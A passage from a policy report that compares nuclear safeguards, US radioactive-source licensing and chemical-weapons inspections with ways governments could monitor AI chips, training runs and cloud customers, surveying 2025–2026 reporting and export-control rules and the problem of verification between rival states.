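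To limit false alarms to one in 20 years, inspectors would have to set the alarm at about 16 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would then set it off only about one time in five. Accounting alone therefore cannot meet the agency's goal at a large plant of this kind, so the agency also relies on cameras, seals and frequent visits. Inspectors also add up the differences over several years, because someone might remove a little at a time. This is termed "protracted diversion" in the glossary and is the nuclear equivalent of structuring.

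The accounting is much simpler when the material comes in separate pieces, such as a reactor's fuel assemblies. The unaccounted amount should then be zero, and any other result means something is wrong, though it may only be a clerical mistake.

AI chips can also be counted individually, and they carry serial numbers. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and ships out 5,000, an inspector should find 115,000. If there are only 114,200, measurement error can't explain the missing 800. The operator would have to produce a record of scrapped or returned chips, or admit to a mistake.

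At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 800 missing chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Doing so within one year would take about 7,900 H100s, which is one way to define a significant quantity of chips. By that definition, Nvidia's output for 2026 contains about 2,900 significant quantities. A regulator would have to keep lowering the figure as training becomes more efficient, whereas the IAEA has kept its figure for plutonium at 8 kg for decades.

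### What nobody declared

A country can have a secret plant even if the material accounts balance perfectly at every declared one. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and found the material in order, while Iraq ran a weapons programme elsewhere, partly in buildings next to the ones they inspected. The agency learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

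In response, the IAEA's board approved a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A country that accepts it must report on the rest of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, this includes research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' in some cases, according to an IAEA fact sheet. They can also wipe surfaces to collect dust, even away from declared sites, because a few particles can show that someone has enriched uranium nearby.

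Countries choose whether to accept the protocol. Once one has, the IAEA examines everything it knows about the country and may conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The EU notes that the IAEA has reached this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have both full safeguards and the protocol. Almost three decades after the protocol was introduced, the agency has therefore reached the conclusion for just over half of the countries that gave it the extra powers.

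North Korea is the clearest case of nuclear accounting detecting a problem that governments then failed to stop. In 1992 it declared a stock of plutonium and some nuclear waste. The IAEA found that the two did not match, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had admitted. When inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste, North Korea refused. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Inspectors had detected the problem 14 years before the test, within months of their first visit, but other governments could not agree on an effective way to stop the programme.

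In Iran, the agency has lost track of material it had measured. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A year later the agency could not say how much of the stock was left, in what form, or where, according to Azatutyun, the Armenian service of Radio Free Europe. The agency's inspectors had visited only the power reactor at Bushehr since its previous report in February.

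According to the IAEA's (2026) report to its board, Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking for inspectors to return quickly, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. By then the one-month goal was more than a year overdue. Iranian officials had also accused the agency of helping to prepare the ground for the attacks. A country that gave a rival a full list of its data centres would have a similar worry, because the rival could use the list to choose targets.

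### Radioactive sources in the United States

Hospitals use highly radioactive material to treat cancer, and engineers use it to look for cracks in welds. Someone could spread it with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb", although it cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Lost material can also kill people by accident. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and opened it. Four people died, and about 250 were contaminated.

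American buyers of radioactive material need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the 39 states to which it has delegated licensing. The rules sort quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. As NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains, the special security requirements apply only to categories 1 and 2. A national database tracks each source in these two categories. Anyone who makes, ships, receives or disposes of one must report it by the end of the next business day, whereas the DEA could wait a year for a complete picture of opioid shipments. Every January, each holder also checks its stock against the database.

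GAO, Congress's audit agency, has repeatedly tested whether false applicants could get licences to buy radioactive material. In 2007 its investigators obtained a licence for a fictitious company, and sellers agreed to supply devices that together held a dangerous quantity of the material. The regulators then tightened their checks. When GAO repeated the test for its 2016 report, *Nuclear Security*, officials turned away two of three false applicants but gave the third a licence.

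Investigators next tested the sellers. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), they bought a category 3 quantity of radioactive material from two vendors, and both delivered. GAO urged the NRC to require vendors to confirm category 3 licences with the regulator immediately, as they already had to for the stronger categories. According to Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials*, GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities because the checks on them were stricter.

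GAO's tests were a handful of attempts by professionals, so they don't measure how often false buyers succeed. They show that a licence is a reliable safeguard only if the seller can check it. A similar check would be easy to adopt for chips, and a seller or cloud company should confirm a large customer's registration with the office that issued it. Any chip regulator also has reason to test its system with false customers, since the NRC's weaknesses were found because another agency looked for them.

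### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it applies the same weapons ban and the same inspections to every member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each government must declare its relevant chemicals and plants every year, and OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) tracks these filings. The treaty has three lists of chemicals. The first covers weapons such as nerve agents, along with their closest precursors, which have hardly any other use. The third includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use by the tonne to make plastics.

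Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also be declared, even if they have never handled a listed chemical, because some of them could switch to making weapons. This is the closest existing parallel to an AI data centre, since the concern is what the equipment could do. For 2024 and 2025 the OPCW planned 200 inspections of industrial sites a year, 130 of them at plants of this kind. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so the average site would be visited about once every 25 years, although those with more dangerous chemicals get more attention. Inspections this infrequent can do little more than build confidence between countries, which is how DESNZ, the British energy department that handles them in the UK, describes their purpose to companies.

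Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets from the start, and the industry helped to negotiate the treaty's protections for them. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need, and they sign secrecy agreements. A plant can keep some sensitive data locked up on site, where inspectors can consult it but not take it away. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set the instrument to compare it only with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they learn whether a banned substance is present but not what else the company makes. Some designs for checking AI computations are meant to give similarly narrow answers.

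When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. If other countries did the same, the treaty's guarantees would be much weaker.

The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The country can still cover equipment unrelated to the accusation, and it can wait up to four and a half days after the inspectors arrive before letting them into the site.

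No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States has for years formally accused Russia and Iran of breaking it. An accuser may have to reveal how it knows where to look, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the other side used the delay before the inspection to clean up. It may also expect a challenge in return. The decision is left to governments because the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, has no power to start an investigation itself (OPCW, 2025).

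Syria shows how much a member of the OPCW can hide. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. After the government fell in December 2024, the organisation said there might be more than 100 sites connected with the programme, far more than Syria had declared.

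### A programme that expired

The international treaties have no end date, but domestic law often does. Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006 because, after the September 11 attacks, the United States worried that terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or blow up a chemical plant. Companies that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. The department identified the riskiest sites, which numbered about 3,200 in recent years. It approved their security plans and inspected them.

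The weak point of the Homeland Security rules was that they relied on companies to come forward. In 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. The owner had told a state agency that it stored 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but it had never filed with Homeland Security, which did not know that the rules covered the site.

Congress had given the programme an expiry date and extended it several times. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed on 28 July. After that, inspectors could enter plants only if invited, and companies could no longer check new staff against the government's list of suspected terrorists. More than a third of earlier inspections had found at least one security gap. Two years later Congress still had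 not revived the programme.

An expiry date is a sensible safeguard against a monitoring power that outlives its purpose, but here it ended a programme that nearly every member of the House wanted to keep. A law on AI chips could reduce the risk of an unwanted lapse by making the power continue unless Congress votes to end it, or by allowing a year's grace while legislators debate renewal. Either option would give a foreign government some warning before the power ended, though neither would reassure it much.

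### Where chips resemble these materials

| Measure | Nuclear safeguards | US radioactive sources | Chemical weapons inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People and firms watched | Few: over 1,300 sites | Moderate: licensed hospitals and firms | Fairly few: about 5,000 plants open to inspection |
| What the state or inspectorate learns | A lot about the material: type, weight and place | Who holds each strong source, and where | Chemicals, quantities and equipment, with limits to protect secrets |
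| Work left to firms | A lot: measure, keep books, host cameras | Moderate: report transfers, guard sources, check buyers | Moderate: declare and admit inspectors |
| States taking part | Almost all, but five nuclear powers, including the US and China, are exempt from compulsory inspection | One | Almost all, including rivals, on equal terms |
| Miss rate it can tolerate | Very low: one bomb's worth matters | Low for the strongest sources, higher for category 3 | Low for weapons, but most plants go years without a visit |

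The counting part of these systems suits AI chips well, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories. Chips also lose their value, unlike plutonium. A chip that disappears today will be slow by the standards of the early 2030s, whereas half of a stock of plutonium-239 will remain after 24,000 years. But there are far more chips every year, so if a fixed percentage goes missing, the amount of missing computing power keeps growing.

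The main difference between uranium and AI chips is how much work it takes to go from lawful to forbidden use. Most uranium in civilian reactors cannot be made into a bomb without further enrichment, which takes special equipment and usually months. Inspectors can look for that equipment, and they base their schedule on how long enrichment takes. A data centre can switch from serving chatbot users to a forbidden training run within a day, using the same chips, so a monthly chip count would not detect the change.

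Dust wiped from a surface can show that someone enriched uranium in a building years earlier. Training an AI model leaves no such trace on the chips, so the evidence is in the operator's logs, which last only as long as the operator keeps them.

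## What chip makers and cloud companies already have to report

An operator's logs help a government only if the operator has to keep them and hand them over. By December 2026, several governments had imposed such duties by law, though on different companies and for different purposes. The European Union makes AI developers declare their largest models. American rules are strictest for companies that sell chips abroad, and since November they have also covered foreign data centres that rent those chips to Chinese customers. Far fewer rules apply to computing inside the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are.

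### Developers and their training runs

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required companies to report large training runs. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry. Any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department. It also had to report how it protected the model's parameters from theft and what its safety tests had found. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s in one data centre, also had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

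The department proposed in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office. He revoked the order within hours and counted the duty to share safety results among Biden's most "radical practices" (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 FLOP, came out the next month. The order covered planned training runs, so officials may have heard about Grok-3 in advance, but they lost the right to ask about nearly all later models of that size.

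The European rule has lasted longer. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

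A developer can calculate the figure from its chips and training time, using the earlier formula, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The Commission's guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. Nuclear accounting is stricter, but this is accurate enough to tell a leading model from a small one. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, so it need not become outdated as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports did.

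The EU's rule applies only to developers who put a model on the European market, so a company that keeps its model to itself, or sells it only in China, does not have to report anything. The rule also relies on the developer's own figure. The Commission can demand documents and question the company, but cloud providers do not have to send it a corresponding figure for comparison.

Two American states instead use a compute threshold only to determine who must comply with their laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within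 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but they don't have to report the size of their training runs.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. However, it sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for most incident reports and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

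In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) lists the California and New York laws among those that could be affected, though the task force had not yet sued anyone.

### Early access to finished models

In June 2026 the Trump administration took up federal oversight of leading models after all, but of the finished models rather than the computing used to train them. Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are covered, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5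 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains, so the size of the training run does not determine coverage.

The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that had much the same effect. Anthropic now needed an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public lost access to both. The department never published the letter, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos at first returned only for approved American institutions.

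Without waiting for a letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had shared the partners' names with officials, and it got the go-ahead for a general launch in July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing without any law from Congress. In October the administration had still not published its framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who may read it.

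Conner's description fits what happened to the two companies, although nobody can say how the framework works while it is secret. The episode shows that leading developers will give a government very close access at short notice, at least when they would otherwise lose their customers. Its relevance to compute monitoring is limited, though, because officials needed no help finding these models. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, and companies normally announce models they want to sell. Access before release does not reveal a model that its developer never intends to release.

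### What chip sellers must find out

American rules on selling chips are far more detailed. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers the existing restrictions on sales to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule, and BIS never enforced it.

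A narrower rule followed in January 2026. It concerns the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, along with chips of similar or lower performance. BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse to let such chips go to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application on its merits if the seller meets a list of conditions. The main ones are these:

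- The seller's total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in computing power, stay within 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports do not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- The buyer has procedures for checking its own customers, and the seller sends BIS a description of them.
- The seller lists everyone expected to rent the chips remotely who is based in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or has a parent company there.
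- A buyer that rents out the chips promises not to pass on model parameters trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims.

The seller must also describe the physical security of the building where the chips will go, and confirm that no military or intelligence user will get remote access.

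Alexander used this rule as evidence that bank-style checks on chip customers already exist. The rule partly supports him. It uses the banking term "Know Your Customer" and requires the seller to ask about its customer's customers, which is more than banks usually do. However, the conditions apply only to certain chips, and only when a company exports them from the United States to users in China or Macau. Nvidia can sell any number of H200s in Texas without filling in this form, whereas a bank must identify everyone who opens an account. The rule also loosened export controls, since it made possible some sales that BIS would otherwise have refused.

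BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year and estimated that they would require 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. This estimate almost certainly leaves out the work of finding out who will rent the chips. The rule appears to cover few transactions compared with the millions of reports that banks file.

A condition on a sale also produces information only if the sale goes ahead. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites reports from that month that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told Chinese companies to buy them only if necessary. Beijing had little reason to welcome the terms, since American officials would learn who was using the chips in China while China would learn nothing about American data centres.

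The administration also drafted a wider rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation". BIS sent the final rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) reports that the rule would have required American approval before advanced AI chips could go to buyers anywhere in the world. Such a requirement would have given the United States something close to a register of exported chips.

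Under these rules, BIS does not learn where a chip is a year after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location and would require sellers to report signs of smuggling. The January rule contains no such requirement. Other bills pending that month concerned how much Congress itself knows about the trade. The AI Overwatch Act, for example, would give legislators 30 days' notice before BIS could license a sale to China, similar to the notice they get for arms sales.

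### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

The idea that cloud companies should identify their customers predates the current concern about AI. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring them to identify foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers. The department published a proposal three years later, after an order from Biden had added AI training to the task.

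The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would have had to collect details including the names of the customer's real owners, its means of payment and the internet addresses from which it used the account (Mondaq, *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers*, 2024). Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have faced the same requirements.

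The proposed rule would also have required cloud companies to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024). Each company would have had to certify its programme to the government once a year and would have been held responsible for its resellers' failures. American customers would have been largely exempt.

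The US Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule is the nearest any government has come to applying bank rules to cloud companies, but it seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rented them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Renting looked lawful because BIS had long advised that a company selling computing time was not exporting anything. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license remote access to a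 chip as it licenses the chip itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill had not become law by November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without it, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The document also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

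The amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value. An H100 has 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, those chips would need a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than today's leading developers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that companies could have exported more than twice as much without a licence under the abandoned Diffusion Rule.

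The rule's drafters seem to have learned from banks' trouble with structuring, in which customers split up cash transactions to stay under the reporting threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule counts a Chinese customer's use across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that work as a single pool. The rule also covers use through a middleman, where a data centre's customer is training a model for a Chinese company.

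Sellers must find out whether a foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone in China or the other listed countries owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. Sellers therefore have less discretion than banks have with a suspicious transaction.

The duty continues after the sale. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence for the change. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Sellers must warn buyers about this requirement even when the sale needs no licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access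 To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Sellers keep most of this information in their own files and must be able to produce it. BIS sees it when someone applies for a licence or when BIS investigates. Regular reports are less common. BIS now requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but American-owned companies there are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the products. The rule also exempts systems for recommending products or content, but suppliers must report data centres that serve Chinese customers only with such systems.

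The November rule shows how a government can get foreign firms to cooperate without a treaty. A Malaysian data centre has no obligation to the Commerce Department as such, but it needs Nvidia's chips, just as foreign banks need dollars. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. This leverage lasts only as long as the United States and its allies make the best chips, and it gives no access to data centres that run on Huawei chips.

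The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the legal authority for all of it, because BIS had supported the bill in Congress, apparently thinking it needed a new law. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS also maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, and it urges companies that took part to report themselves. It is accepting comments on the rule until January 2027.

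A chip foundry such as TSMC needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless American rules recognise the company that designed them. The November rule left fewer ways around this requirement, which makes it harder for a Chinese firm to have its own AI chip made abroad under another company's name.

### What a cloud bill already shows

A cloud company charges by the chip-hour, so its invoices already record how many chips a customer used and for how long.

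Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. The bill covers 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would perform about 10^25 operations, which is the European threshold. The provider may not know the actual percentage. If it is between 30% and 50%, the total is between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^25, so the provider can't be certain from the bill whether the customer crossed the threshold. The provider can still rule out a training run of 10^26 operations on these chips alone, because even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, which no real training run achieves, they could not have performed more than about 5 × 10^25 operations in the month.

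Billing data are therefore more useful for ruling customers out than for proving that a customer did a large run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so a regulator looking for runs above that size could ignore every customer whose bill is too small to cover that many hours, which is nearly all of them.

The bill is a weaker guide to what the chips are used for, since a company serving a popular chatbot may use as many as one training a model. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider also knows what kind of cluster the customer ordered and how its chips are connected, which helps because these tend to differ between training and inference. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data,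 but they still know the chip-hours because they have to bill for them.

Regulators can use the same records to check what a developer says about itself. Suppose a developer tells the European Commission it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, but its cloud bill for the period shows 20 million H100-hours. If all that time went into the declared run, the chips were working at 11% of their peak speed. The developer may have a good explanation, such as failed experiments, smaller models or chatbot traffic, but the Commission would know what to ask and the developer would have to answer.

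### Banking rules for cloud companies

Egan and Heim propose legally requiring American cloud companies to make such checks. The government would work with industry to set a compute threshold, then tell cloud companies what to check, record and report once a customer reaches it. It would also set up an office in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

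They suggest setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of customers would have reached it then, and all could afford the paperwork. A cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and begin its checks before the customer reached the threshold. It would ask for the customer's registration papers, directors and real owners, and for a general description of the project. If usage later seemed not to match that description, the company would check again.

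Governments would define which customers count as high-risk. Egan and Heim's suggestions include companies under American sanctions, companies whose owners or directors have strong ties to a country of concern, and customers whose money comes from an unclear source or who request far more computing power than today's leading models need. The computing threshold would need constant updating, but it is one of the few warning signs on the list that concern AI and not just the customer's identity. A cloud company could check most of the others against lists that banks already use.

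Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers because it would push China to build its own industry and cost American companies business. Since a provider can cut off access to rented chips, which a seller can't do with exported ones, they preferred to monitor customers first and restrict particular ones later.

The United States has instead adopted customer checks to deny rivals access to chips. The November rule requires sellers to ask many of the questions on Egan and Heim's list, but only to find out whether a customer is Chinese or from another embargoed country. A French or American company that rents 100,000 chips abroad for a training run has to show who owns the company, but doesn't have to disclose anything about the run. The part of the scheme that would inform officials about dangerous developments at home is still only a proposal.

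The scheme's designers acknowledge several problems. A customer's stated purpose is hard to verify without looking at the customer's data. A customer could also divide a project among several cloud companies. The companies could share information to catch this, but American competition law may restrict what rivals tell one another, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. It would be simpler for the companies to send the totals to a government office that adds them up, as the DEA now does for opioid orders.

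A rule for cloud companies would leave a larger gap if it didn't cover in-house computing, because it would miss developers that train on their own chips, such as Google and Meta. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of covering it but leave the details for further research. The comparison with banks fails here because banks report on their customers, while these developers would be reporting on themselves.

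The results would depend heavily on staffing. Egan and Heim note that American banks largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting. They put the budget proposed for FinCEN in 2024 at $229 million, including the cost of 350 staff. According to Mayer Brown, Congress set aside at least $10 million in 2026 for BIS to enforce its restrictions on who uses AI chips and for what. BIS has far fewer companies to watch than FinCEN, but they are spread around the world, and the agency must now also assess who owns their customers.

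### Pooling public records

Some monitoring can be done without imposing new duties on anyone. A 2026 idea called "AML for AI" (AML stands for anti-money-laundering) is to combine public records and look for signs of a large computing project. A company that wants 30,000 chips has to import servers, find a building, apply for a grid connection and hire technicians. Each step can leave a trace in customs data, planning permits, electricity filings or job advertisements, and satellites can photograph the building. A single trace means little, but a newly registered company that leases a warehouse, asks for 40 megawatts and imports servers through three different agents would deserve a closer look.

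Epoch AI's map of data centres already works partly this way, and commercial analysts sell similar data to investors. The use of company records would be new, and would help because people can use shell companies to hide chips as well as money. Investigators would link owners, addresses and shipments across countries, as financial investigators link accounts.

Using public information is the cheapest form of monitoring, and it requires no cooperation from the company or country being monitored. But customs and ownership records are open in only some countries, and the United States has just abandoned its ownership register for American companies. A government could use open records to work out which building to ask about, but it would still need a legal right to ask.

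### The levels that are still empty

Set against the six levels of monitoring described earlier, the rules of December 2026 look like this:

| Level | In force | Proposed, dropped or repealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register chips and sites | Licences and some monthly reports for American chips abroad; no register inside the United States | Biden's reports on large clusters, revoked in 2025; the global licence draft, withdrawn in 2026; a bill on chip location |
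| Report runs above a threshold | EU: models above 10^25 FLOP on the European market | US: runs above 10^26 FLOP, revoked in 2025 |
| Identify customers | Sellers must learn about the customers of foreign data centres that use American chips | The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies; Egan and Heim's scheme |
| Inspect sites | Occasional American export checks abroad; no routine inspections | Inspections under Plan A and similar agreements |
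| Check what the chips compute | Nothing | Research designs only |
| Halt the computation | No general power; BIS can refuse licences, and in June 2026 it cut off access to two models | Plan A's remote switch |

A different government office collects some of the information at each of the first three levels, for its own reasons, and nobody has to compare the results. The Commission receives figures from developers but not the cloud bills that could confirm them. BIS can find out who rents chips in Malaysia but not how large a model they trained. California learns about accidents and internal risks but not about the training runs behind them.

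The American customer rules exist to keep chips from China, so they do not cover data centres in the United States. The November rule applies to overseas data centres and places no matching duty on one in Virginia, although Feith told the Senate that Chinese companies also rent chips there. BIS therefore has a clearer right to learn who is using 800 H100s in Johor than who is using the equivalent of 700,000 at New Carlisle, Indiana. Getting reports on New Carlisle would not require cooperation from rivals, because the companies and the chips are under American law. The government asked the companies for such reports until January 2025.

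## What rival states would have to let each other see

If American companies reported every large run at the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, the Chinese government would have no reason to believe them, because the reports would come from the companies and officials it suspects. An American regulator can demand a company's logs, compare them with its cloud bills and prosecute anyone who lied. China can do none of this there, and the American government might itself be cheating by running a secret project. Each side needs evidence that would convince it even if the other side's companies and agencies were working together to deceive it.

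*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, discusses two reasons why verification is hard. Evidence that satisfies an inspector may also reveal commercial or military secrets. It is also much harder to prove that nothing forbidden happened than to prove that something permitted did. A developer can show that it trained a model by producing the records, but to show that it trained no other model, it has to account for all its chips, all the time.

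This is like the material balance at a plutonium plant, with chip-hours instead of kilograms. At 40% utilisation, a site with 100,000 H100s performs about 10^26 operations a month. If the operator's records account for 97% of that, the other 3% could hide a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in one draft treaty. This check covers only the chips that the inspectors know about, so they also need some assurance that there are no others.

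### What a state can see without permission

A government can monitor a rival's data centres without its cooperation by photographing them from space, measuring their heat, studying electricity and customs records, and spying. In a 1972 treaty on missile defence, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. An AI agreement could include the same promise, for example by forbidding roofs over cooling equipment.

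These methods work today. Epoch AI used mostly public sources to find sites with 44% of the world's AI compute, and an intelligence agency should be able to find more. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop and deploy their own ways of monitoring foreign compute, so it presumably thinks their present ones fall short.

A satellite can show that a campus exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering questions. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several distant sites, so there may be no single large building to find. Tracking the chips from the factory through sales records is probably more reliable, but it requires cooperation from the chip makers and, for Huawei's chips, from China.

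### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately if the other side consented, but a count would not show what the chips are computing. The host would also reveal the location and layout of its most valuable industrial sites, which could help a rival attack them.

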